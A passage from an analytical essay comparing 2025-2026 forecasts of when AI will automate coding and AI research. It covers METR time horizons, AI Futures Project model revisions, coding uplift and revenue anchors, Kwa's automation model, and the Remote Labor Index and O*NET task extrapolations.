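How a forecaster applies the discount matters even more. Suppose AI's horizon on real work is 32 times shorter than on METR's tasks, close to the ratio Naam found at OpenAI. Raising the ten-year requirement 32-fold adds only about three months on the superexponential curve. If the forecaster instead lowers the starting horizon 32-fold, the project recommends tying the doubling time to the horizon, so that shorter horizons double more slowly. The discount then adds 31 months.

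Lowering the starting point this way implies that horizons on real work now double every 7.6 months, while benchmark horizons double every 4.5 months. Repeating the kind of measurements Naam used could test this.

METR's later data fall between the two sides' positions. Starting from one hour in March 2025, the time horizon would reach about seven hours by November 2026 with a seven-month doubling time, 22 hours with a constant 4.5-month doubling time, and 48 hours on the superexponential curve. METR measured 27 hours. The comparison is rough because the project chose its parameters for 80% horizons and METR has changed its tasks. Still, growth was clearly faster than the old seven-month trend and probably slower than the superexponential curve.

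titotal also showed that several curves fit the past data about equally well while giving dates from less than a year away to never. The project agreed, but replied that the alternative to modeling is relying on intuition alone, and that intuition plus a flawed model is better. People cannot avoid the question, since someone deciding whether to start law school has to assume something about when AI will be able to do legal work.

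Some of titotal's readers thought the real problem was what a long time horizon would mean in practice. One noted that people still write their own emails, even though most take less than an hour and models can do many hour-long tasks. Another replied that a superhuman coder must, by definition, handle messy, open-ended work, and that the forecast included extra time for this, though perhaps too little. A third thought that what a one-year horizon means matters more than whether it arrives in three years or seven.

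### The December 2025 model

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) replaced the earlier model and forecast full coding automation about three to five years later than that model had. With Lifland's median parameters and superexponential growth in both models, the forecast date for the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031.

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less speed-up from AI before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
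| Slower growth in the leading company's computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Including the computing power that experiments need | 1 year |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |

The two-year item combines two changes. First, the new model includes diminishing returns, since ideas become harder to find. In the old model, if AI doubled the pace of research, progress stayed twice as fast forever. Second, the new model uses smaller speed-ups from the AI systems that precede the superhuman coder. About half of that reduction comes from the bug, and the rest comes from a more cautious way of filling in the intermediate values.

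The project says these modeling changes mattered more than new evidence. It quantifies the effect of only one piece of evidence, the slower-than-expected growth of 80% time horizons on benchmarks, which added 0.6 years to its forecast. It cites METR's slowdown result as a reason to distrust researchers who say that AI has more than doubled their productivity, but attributes no specific delay to it. The model thus came closer to the field evidence mainly because its makers corrected their reasoning.

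Lifland then moved the model's date for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid 2032, mostly to allow for unknown errors and possible shortages of training data. A general allowance like this covers some of the same errors as a discount for weak field results, so a forecaster who applies both may count the same uncertainty twice.

### Grading AI 2027

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their scenario's specific predictions with events and found that the quantitative measures had advanced at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year in the scenario would take about 18 months, and the step from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid 2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff shifted that period to between mid 2028 and mid 2030.

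The results behind the average varied widely. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, well short of the predicted 85%. METR's 80% time horizon advanced at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the scenario's published curve, which contained an error.

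The speed-up of AI research was far behind the scenario's pace, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate for early 2025. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was about what they had originally assumed for the start of the scenario. Measured against the scenario, the speed-up had therefore barely advanced in nine months, even if it had grown from a lower starting point.

A critic calculated from the grading that uplift was at only 17% of what the scenario had predicted, and objected that the 65% mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data-center construction. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Revenue is also a real-world measure, and customers presumably pay for something useful, but it doesn't measure how much faster AI makes researchers. The critic was right to give uplift more weight than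 it gets in an average of many measures, because the forecast relies on AI speeding up its own development.

By August, Lifland and colleagues put the overall pace at 70% to 90%, with uplift still furthest behind. At a 75% pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid 2027, and at 60% in early 2028. Kokotajlo used this method to move his median one month earlier than his model's result.

### Earlier dates in 2026

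The April 2026 update relied on benchmarks. Kokotajlo and colleagues switched to a new version of METR's time-horizon data, added Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and shortened their doubling times. They also noted that Claude Code had reached annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release, but did not list this among the main reasons for the update.

The forecasters gave some weight to AI company researchers who kept predicting that automated research was near. They reasoned that if nobody at those companies expected full coding automation by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do must count slightly in its favor. This is correct, but the researchers could also be generalizing from the same benchmarks and the same inflated sense of their own speed.

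Four months earlier, Kokotajlo had listed the evidence he would look for. He would move his dates earlier if time horizons kept growing or if AI revenue grew fourfold or more in 2026, and later if revenue grew twofold or less. He most wanted a reliable trend in coding uplift, ideally from a good study every six months, and said he might rebuild the model around it.

He had thought it more likely than not that growth in time horizons would slow within a year or two, but they have since grown faster than he expected. Revenue also grew quickly, and in August the forecasters' median estimates of the leading company's revenue growth were five to seven times a year. But the series of uplift studies never appeared. The project still made uplift its preferred anchor in August, using staff surveys and informed guesses along with METR's trials. Uplift is more relevant than the time horizon, but the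 measurements of it are much weaker.

### Greenblatt's condition

Ryan Greenblatt wrote in an April 2026 post for Redwood Research that if Anthropic truly had a 4x serial labor acceleration, his median for the Automated Coder would move from about four years away, close to Lifland's, to 1.3 years away, or the summer of 2027. His median for AI that matches human researchers at AI research as a whole would move from five years away to 2.5.

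Almost all of this change would come from concluding that AI was already closer to the milestone, rather than from expecting faster progress. A single estimate of labor acceleration can therefore move the forecast date by years, whereas a constant discount on time horizons often moves it by months. Labor acceleration is direct evidence of how much human work remains, which a forecaster who uses time horizons has to guess.

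Greenblatt expected evidence about uplift to matter to people on both sides. Some Anthropic employees would presumably forecast later dates if uplift proved much lower than they thought, and people who doubt that AI will become very capable within ten years would change their views somewhat if a credible measurement showed high uplift.

Anthropic may since have come close to meeting his condition, because his formula and METR's November assessment together imply a labor acceleration of about 3.7x. Counting 1.3 years from November 2026 would give early 2028, but this date is only illustrative because he stated the condition for April.

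### The reversal in November 2026

The AI Futures Project responded more strongly. Kokotajlo, the forecaster with the earliest dates, had given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. After METR's assessment, Lifland and colleagues all expected such a researcher in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

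Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given a less than 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November 2026. AI's contribution to research had been the part of the *AI 2027* scenario furthest behind schedule, but by METR's estimate it was now five months ahead. The forecasters had found that their first model assumed too much speed-up too soon, and they seem to have corrected too far.

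The forecasters kept the model and selected the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. In those futures, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026 made the dates later, because it ruled out many of the futures with the fastest growth. This is a quick way to use new evidence, but very few of the original simulations matched it, so the result depends on the model's least typical settings. The forecasters looked for what had gone wrong in the model but reached no firm conclusion. They gave more weight to simpler extrapolations, most of which pointed to the second half of 2027 or to 2028.

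Tom Davidson of the research organization Forethought built the Full Takeoff Model, which estimates how much computing power it takes to go from automating 20% of AI research and development tasks to automating all of them. The model originally predicted AGI in 2040. Newer data on computing power and algorithms, not field trials, moved that to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a similar model from Epoch AI, gives 2034 with its median settings.

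Davidson thought METR's report was a stronger reason to expect early automation of AI research than to expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI keeps accelerating its own progress after that research is automated. An explosion depends on whether that feedback loop can sustain itself without more computing power.

Others also revised their forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a risk of AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Because they were all reacting to one report about one company, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the report.

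In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that people changed their forecasts too quickly. He includes himself, having at first largely endorsed METR's findings. He says that even if AI is taking over AI research, this doesn't show that an AI research system would soon match experts in every other field. People who forecast late dates often expect delays at that stage, for instance because data from other fields takes time to collect. METR did not study this, so its report gives them no reason to drop the objection. Tadepalli's point applies much more to forecasts for all white-collar work than to those for the Automated Coder, which only has to write software at an AI company.

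Naam disputes even the narrower forecast. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, the time horizons in *AI 2027* are 111 times as long as those OpenAI observes in its own work and 114 times as long as Google's. A constant 111-fold gap equals 6.8 doublings, or about two years at the current rate of one doubling every 3.6 months. He and METR may both be right, because a company's research can speed up considerably while its agents still fail too often to work unsupervised on long tasks.

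## Forecasting dates from real-world measures instead of benchmarks

Forecasters can avoid part of the dispute over time horizons by extrapolating measures closer to real work, such as how much AI speeds up engineers, how much customers pay for it, or how many paid projects it completes. Several forecasters did this in 2026, and most of their dates fall between 2027 and 2032. These dates are not consistently later than those based on benchmarks.

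### Why forecasters wanted another anchor

The AI Futures Project says its original method is serviceable but has huge weaknesses. The time horizon required for the Automated Coder is unknown and may not be finite. The forecast date also depends heavily on how much the growth of time horizons speeds up. Kwa calculates in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* that this parameter alone could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

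A model's time horizon also depends heavily on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that 50% horizons on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check are about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. The author had expected a ratio of about four. On randomly selected internal tasks at AI companies, horizons seem to be a half to a third as long as on METR's. The longest of these horizons is therefore 40 to 60 times the shortest, a gap equal to about 20 months of progress at the current doubling time of 3.6 months.

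Coding uplift is harder to measure, but it is clearer what level of uplift would mean that coding is almost fully automated. If AI makes engineers 20 times as fast, people must be doing only a small share of the work, however long the tasks are.

### The three-parameter uplift model

Lifland and colleagues assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. They subtract one because an uplift of 1x means that AI has no effect. If uplift is *U*₀ today, must reach *U*\* for the milestone, and the part above one doubles every *D* months, then

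$$\text{wait} = D \times \log_2\left(\frac{U^*-1}{U_0-1}\right)$$

In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current coding uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one, and an uplift of 20x for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus one would have to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The Automated Coder would then arrive in May 2028.

METR's late-2025 trial gave lower speedups, 1.2x for returning developers and 1.04x for new ones. The wait is 33 months starting from 1.2x and 44 months starting from 1.04x.

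| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Doublings to reach 20x | Date if doubling takes 5 months | Date if doubling takes 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 2.7 | September 2027 | November 2028 |
| 2x | 4.2 | May 2028 | March 2030 |
| 1.2x | 6.6 | May 2029 | February 2032 |
| 1.04x | 8.9 | April 2030 | January 2034 |

The doubling time matters most. If today's uplift is 2x, raising the doubling time from 5 to 10 months delays the date by 21 months, almost as much as cutting today's uplift to 1.04x. Errors in these two inputs also compound, so a forecaster who accepts both the lowest trial result and the slower growth would forecast 2034. The uplift required at the end matters much less, since requiring 32x instead of 20x adds under four months.

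Treating the trial results as the uplift for August 2026 is probably too pessimistic, because METR began the trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. If uplift was 1.2x in November 2025 and the doubling time was five months, it would have reached 1.7x by August 2026. The forecast date would then be August 2028, only three months later than Kokotajlo's. The same correction to 1.04x gives July 2029.

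The formula works badly when uplift is close to 1x. No trial so far could distinguish 1.02x from 1.04x, yet uplift minus one doubles between them. METR's first trial found that developers worked at 0.84 times their normal speed, which makes uplift minus one negative, so the formula gives no date.

### Where the five-month doubling time comes from

The growth rate depends on two surveys of Anthropic's staff. The first gave a median uplift of 1.25x with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the second, seven months later, gave a geometric mean of 4x with Mythos Preview. Uplift minus one therefore rose 12-fold, doubling about every two months. Mythos Preview was ahead of the long-term trend in Anthropic's benchmark scores, so Lifland and colleagues instead used the date when the trend would have reached its scores, which lengthens the doubling time to 3.5 months. Lifland and Greenblatt both thought growth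 was slower, so Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of five months.

The AI Futures Project accepts that the employees probably exaggerate, but argues that this would not explain the growth unless the exaggeration had increased significantly. That argument would be reasonable if the surveys were comparable, but the 1.25x came from a group selected for heavy use of Claude Code, while Anthropic's broader survey in August 2025 gave 1.5x. Starting from 1.5x, with the same adjustment for Mythos Preview, gives a doubling time of about five months. Kokotajlo's estimate therefore looks more plausible than the calculation behind it, although it still relies on employees' self-reports.

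The analysis of Codex contributors by Epoch AI, which doesn't depend on self-reports, also suggests that uplift is growing but cannot give a rate.

### What happens inside the full model

The AI Futures Project's full model uses the same estimates in a more complicated way. It represents coding as many tasks of varying difficulty. It uses today's uplift to set how much of the work AI can already do, and the current growth rate of uplift to set how quickly AI takes over the rest. The model then calculates when a company would rather have only AI than only people.

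With Kokotajlo's estimates, the version anchored on uplift gives a median of October 2027, according to output that a reader quoted in the comments on the AI Futures Project's August post. That is seven months earlier than the simple formula's median, and the 80% interval runs from November 2026 to May 2031. In the full model, AI research speeds up as AI takes over more of it, and uplift doubles faster as the Automated Coder approaches.

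Another reader asked why a large speed-up should make a company willing to lose its programmers. A tool can multiply a programmer's output many times and still produce nothing without a programmer. Under the strictest form of Amdahl's law this objection is decisive, because if only people can do 5% of the work, the company still needs them when the speed-up reaches 20x. A project member replied that AI was taking over coding continuously and would eventually do all of it, so uplift can indicate how much remains. The model builds in that assumption with an automation curve that would level off above 100%, so AI passes full automation at a finite level of capability.

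The reply is plausible for tasks that AI can do badly today and will do better later. It is weaker if the remaining work depends on something that improves more slowly. Brendan Halstead, one of the three forecasters, thinks the bottleneck could be AI's alignment and its "epistemics" (broadly, how well it judges what is true). If those qualities improve more slowly than technical skill, and technical skill cannot substitute for them, the uplift trend would slow before reaching 20x.

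### Revenue as an anchor

AI companies' revenue is easier to observe than uplift, and it reflects what customers will pay. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) described a simple extrapolation. Frontier AI companies were then earning about $20 billion a year, and their revenue was growing about 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world's economic output, around the end of 2031. The project gave this some weight but noted that every earlier fast-growing technology sector had eventually leveled off. The projected date also depends heavily on the growth rate, and sixfold annual growth would bring it forward by more than a year.

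The August 2026 version estimates when the leading company's revenue will reach the level that the forecasters associate with an Automated Coder. So far, revenue has risen tenfold for every 15-point rise in the benchmark-based Epoch Capabilities Index. The index was rising by 15 points a year, which matches the tenfold annual growth that Anthropic had sustained for several years. The forecasters expected revenue growth to slow soon and used median rates of fivefold to sevenfold a year.

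The required revenue is a guess, and if a forecaster sets it ten times too low, the predicted date is 14 to 17 months too early at those growth rates. Readers also objected that a company can sell more AI without getting closer to replacing programmers. Some of the revenue comes from corporate trials and from deals in which suppliers finance their own customers, while competition could hold prices down even if capabilities rose. Revenue could therefore make automation look either closer or more distant than it is.

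### Why the three anchors agreed

The forecasters gave uplift the most weight. They thought they knew the level uplift had to reach better than they knew the levels for time horizons and revenue, and they expected uplift's growth to stay closer to exponential than the time horizon's. Kokotajlo gave uplift about half the total weight. He said he was struck that all three measures had independently led him to basically the same date, which made him slightly more confident.

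The three methods were less independent than that suggests. In the full model, each anchor mainly sets the level of capability needed for the Automated Coder. The same assumptions about computing power, staff and algorithmic progress then determine when AI reaches that level. If computing power grew more slowly than the forecasters assumed, all three dates would be later.

The alternative anchors also rely on benchmarks. The revenue method uses the Epoch Capabilities Index directly, and the project used Anthropic's version of the index to adjust the growth of uplift. An error in the benchmark trend could therefore affect every method.

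The same people chose the inputs for all three anchors. Each method includes at least one value that nobody has measured, such as the required time horizon or revenue. The forecasters say they tried not to look at results while choosing parameters but may have been biased toward their existing views. Lifland looked at the simple uplift model's results before setting his uplift parameters.

The dates from Kokotajlo's three anchors were much closer to one another than his forecasts were to his colleagues', and much of that agreement probably reflects one person's judgment. The differences between forecasters are a better guide to the uncertainty. In August, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was 26 months later than Kokotajlo's, and Lifland's 80% interval ran from June 2027 to October 2070. All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

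### Kwa's model of the fraction automated

Kwa's February 2026 model is simpler, with eight parameters instead of the AI Futures Model's 33. He predicts the fraction of AI research and development that AI can automate, *f*, from effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms:

$$f = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\dfrac{E_{1/2}}{C\,S}\right)^{v}}$$

Here *C* is computing power, *S* is algorithmic efficiency, and *E*₁/₂ is the effective compute at which AI automates half the work. The parameter *v* sets how quickly automation rises with effective compute. Across Kwa's range for *v*, going from 50% to 73% automation takes 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute.

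Algorithmic efficiency grows according to

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta}\, S^{1-\beta}$$

where *L* is the number of human researchers. As *f* rises, they concentrate on the remaining tasks, so the same staff get more done. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labor and computing power, and a larger β means that further improvements get harder to find more quickly.

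Kwa assumes that AI automated 25% to 50% of the work in January 2026, equivalent to an uplift of 1.33x to 2x. Each year, algorithms were becoming five times as efficient and computing power was growing 2.6-fold. His median date for 99% automation is in 2032.

This model is closely related to the three-parameter model. Under Amdahl's law, uplift minus one equals *f*/(1 − *f*). On Kwa's curve, that quantity grows exponentially as long as the logarithm of effective compute rises steadily, and Lifland and colleagues also assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. At Kwa's growth rates, which multiply effective compute by 13 each year, and with *v* in the middle of his range, uplift minus one doubles about every nine months. His full range for *v* gives doubling times of about 5 to 14 months, so Kokotajlo's five months is at the fast end. The comparison is rough, because Kwa's uplift is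 equivalent to having more researchers, while the AI Futures Project estimates how much faster engineers work.

Much of the remaining difference comes from using different milestones. Automating 99% of research corresponds to an uplift of 100x, whereas the Automated Coder milestone corresponds to 95% automation and an uplift of 20x. If effective compute kept growing at the January 2026 rate, with automation starting at 37.5%, AI would reach 95% in late 2029 and take another 22 months to reach 99%, in September 2031.

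The speed of automation, *v*, and the difficulty of further progress, β, have the largest effects on Kwa's date. Even with β at 0.9, near the top of his range, the median moves only to 2034. He finds that 99% automation is delayed beyond 2036 only if both parameters are unfavorable. The balance between labor and computing power makes little difference because both grow quickly.

The starting level matters more if field trials are accurate. At a constant growth rate, starting from the 4% automation implied by METR's 1.04x uplift would delay 99% automation from September 2031 to September 2034. Kwa calls his inputs educated guesses, taken from other models and from asking around. He suggests estimating them from transcripts, repeated uplift trials, or counts of what companies automate each year.

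Several of his assumptions favor late dates. In his model, AI never automates all the work, tasks cannot replace one another, and capabilities grow faster than exponentially only if their inputs do. His result is therefore useful evidence that a forecast of the early 2030s does not depend on the AI Futures Project's more aggressive assumptions. But he could not test the model on earlier data, because AI automated so little research before 2025. He also assumes that computing power and staff will keep growing rapidly until 2029.

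### Extrapolating the Remote Labor Index

Scores on paid work don't require guesses about uplift, because people judge the finished projects. On the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues reported a best automation rate of 2.5% in October 2025. The best rate had reached 4.17% by February 2026, and the Center for AI Safety reported 15.8% in July.

A percentage cannot grow exponentially for long, so a forecaster would normally fit a logistic curve, which rises slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off at 100%. The fit is a straight line in the log-odds, the logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate:

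$$\ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = a + bt$$

The log-odds of the three scores are −3.66, −3.14 and −1.67. They rise by about 0.22 a month, and extending that trend gives an automation rate of 50% in March 2027 and 90% in January 2028. The table shows how easily these illustrative dates change.

| Scores or assumption used | 50% of projects | 90% of projects |
|---|---|---|
| All three best scores | March 2027 | January 2028 |
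| Only the scores from February and July | January 2027 | August 2027 |
| July's best score on the $50 budget, 8.33%, instead of 15.8% | December 2027 | April 2029 |
| Changes to the test setup caused half the rise in log-odds | November 2027 | June 2029 |

Two scores are enough to determine a straight line, so only the third is left to check whether the curve has the right shape. The first score represents only six successful projects. Sampling error alone could put the 50% date anywhere between late 2026 and autumn 2027. At low scores, a logistic curve also looks almost the same as exponential growth, which would reach 100% by April 2027.

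The Center also has not published how much each change to the agents' software and budgets contributed to the gains. Some of these gains cannot continue indefinitely, because a company can add each missing application only once.

The dates also assume that AI will eventually be able to do every kind of project. If AI never learned to do a fifth of the projects, the curve would level off at 80%, but the early scores would look much the same.

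New results could test the extrapolation soon. The fit to all three scores predicts an automation rate of about 34% for the best model in December 2026. The slower trend, based on the $50 budget, predicts about 15%. Testing one of the strongest current models would show which prediction is closer.

GDPval is less useful for this purpose because models are close to its ceiling. The same kind of curve, fitted to its best scores, would have reached 95% by about September 2026. When models are this close to a test's ceiling, forecasters can use the trend in scores to estimate when models will reach it, but not when they will automate a job.

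### Worker-rated tasks from across the economy

The broadest extrapolation is *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, by Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026). They started with the task descriptions in O*NET, the US occupational database, and kept the tasks where GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. They then used GPT-5 to turn each description into short, self-contained assignments. The results cover 6,648 tasks and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025.

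People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A score of 7 meant a manager would accept the work without edits, 8 meant it was as good as an average worker's, and 9 meant it was better. Across more than 60,000 ratings, 60% of answers scored at least 7, about 50% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9.

The best models' success rate on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues extend that trend to project success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030, depending on task length, or 85% to 96% for work at least as good as an average worker's. They expect nearly perfect performance at that standard around 2035.

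AI's success depended only weakly on how long a task takes people. Making a task ten times as long lowered the success rate by about 7 percentage points from the 60% average. The slope of the curve relating success to task length was −0.27, compared with −1.08 in METR's data. Mertens and colleagues therefore expect AI to improve gradually across many tasks. Under METR's steeper curve, AI would quickly go from almost always failing at tasks of a given length to almost always succeeding.

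Errors in workers' time estimates are unlikely to explain the difference, because the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5. The shortest tasks in METR's data don't explain it either, because the slope stays steep without them. The difference more likely arises because METR's software and research tasks have more definite answers, while the O*NET tasks draw on a wide mix of knowledge and skills. Tasks in the Remote Labor Index are also very varied, and success on them does not fall with task length.

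Mertens and colleagues calculate that the time horizon on their tasks doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's current 3.6. This figure is misleading because doubling a task's length lowers the success rate by only about 2 percentage points, so a small improvement in success rate doubles the time horizon. The researchers prefer to measure progress by success rates, and the failure rate takes 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve. A forecaster who took 2.7 months as the doubling time for real work would get a much earlier date than the data support.

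Mertens and colleagues describe their projection as an upper bound because computing power and algorithms may improve more slowly in the future. That caution was reasonable, but the newest model in their data is from August 2025, and progress on several other measures has since accelerated. If the log-odds of success have been rising twice as fast since then and continue to, AI would reach the projected 2030 level in late 2027.

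Even then, models with a 92% success rate would be far from automating 92% of work. The assignments supplied all the necessary information, and models answered in at most 700 words. They could not open files, use software or talk to anyone. GPT-4's screening had also removed more than a third of O*NET's tasks. The result is good evidence that AI's progress is broad, but forecasters can use it only to estimate when AI will usually give acceptable written answers.

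### Comparing the dates

The table lists the main extrapolations. The time-horizon date is Kokotajlo's April median for the Automated Coder, which he and his colleagues based mainly on benchmarks. The two dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher come from simple extrapolations that Lifland and colleagues published in November.

| Anchor | Milestone | Date | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Automated Coder | Mid 2028 | The required horizon is unknown |
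| Coding uplift, starting at 2x | Automated Coder | May 2028 | Starting level and growth rely on self-reports |
| Coding uplift, starting at 1.2x | Automated Coder | May 2029 | The trial was old and missed enthusiastic users |
| Self-reported labor uplift | Superhuman AI Researcher | Mid 2028 | Employees may exaggerate |
| Levels of automation at Anthropic | Superhuman AI Researcher | Late 2027 | One company supplied the data |
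| Fraction of AI research automated | 99% automated | 2032 | Inputs are educated guesses |
| AI companies' revenue | $100 trillion a year | End of 2031 | Growth rates change quickly |
| Remote Labor Index | 50% of projects | March 2027 | Three scores and a changing setup |
| Worker-rated O*NET tasks | 88–97% of answers acceptable | 2030 | Short, self-contained tasks and older models |

The dates refer to different achievements, so they cannot be averaged. AI could complete half the projects on the Remote Labor Index and still be unable to replace a company's programmers, or the reverse. The dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher are among the earliest, which is odd because it is a harder milestone than an Automated Coder. The extrapolations for it came after METR's assessment of Anthropic and start from a higher estimate of what AI was already doing.

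In the Automated Coder forecasts, replacing the time horizon with employees' self-reported uplift barely changes the date. Using the unadjusted results of METR's trial delays it by one to two years, while adjusting them for their age reduces the delay to between 3 and 14 months. Real-world evidence therefore supports later dates mainly for forecasters who trust the trial more than the employees' reports, and neither source is good enough to show which date is right.

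Other field measures also disagree with one another. Second Thoughts points out that revenue was at 80% of what *AI 2027* predicted, while uplift lagged far behind. A forecaster who used only one of these measures could have reached a very different conclusion from one who used the other. This disagreement makes the close match between Kokotajlo's uplift and revenue anchors more surprising and less reassuring.

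Forecasts of employment imply a much slower effect on the wider economy. The median community forecasts in Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* give changes in US employment of +1% for 2027, −0.5% for 2030 and −4% for 2035. These forecasts are compatible with an Automated Coder in 2028 if other employers adopt AI slowly or if displaced workers find new jobs, but they would be much harder to reconcile with AI replacing most remote workers by 2030.

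Individual tasks can also take longer to automate than a general trend suggests. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher estimated when AI could do some of his own work well enough for him to use the result. One task was moving an article from Google Docs to two websites. An AI agent had tried this and failed, largely because of the footnotes. He gave AI a 10% chance of succeeding by the end of 2026, working very slowly, and a 50% chance by mid-2028. In the simple uplift model, AI replaces a company's software engineers at about that time, but his forecast is one person's judgment about a task that depends on operating websites.
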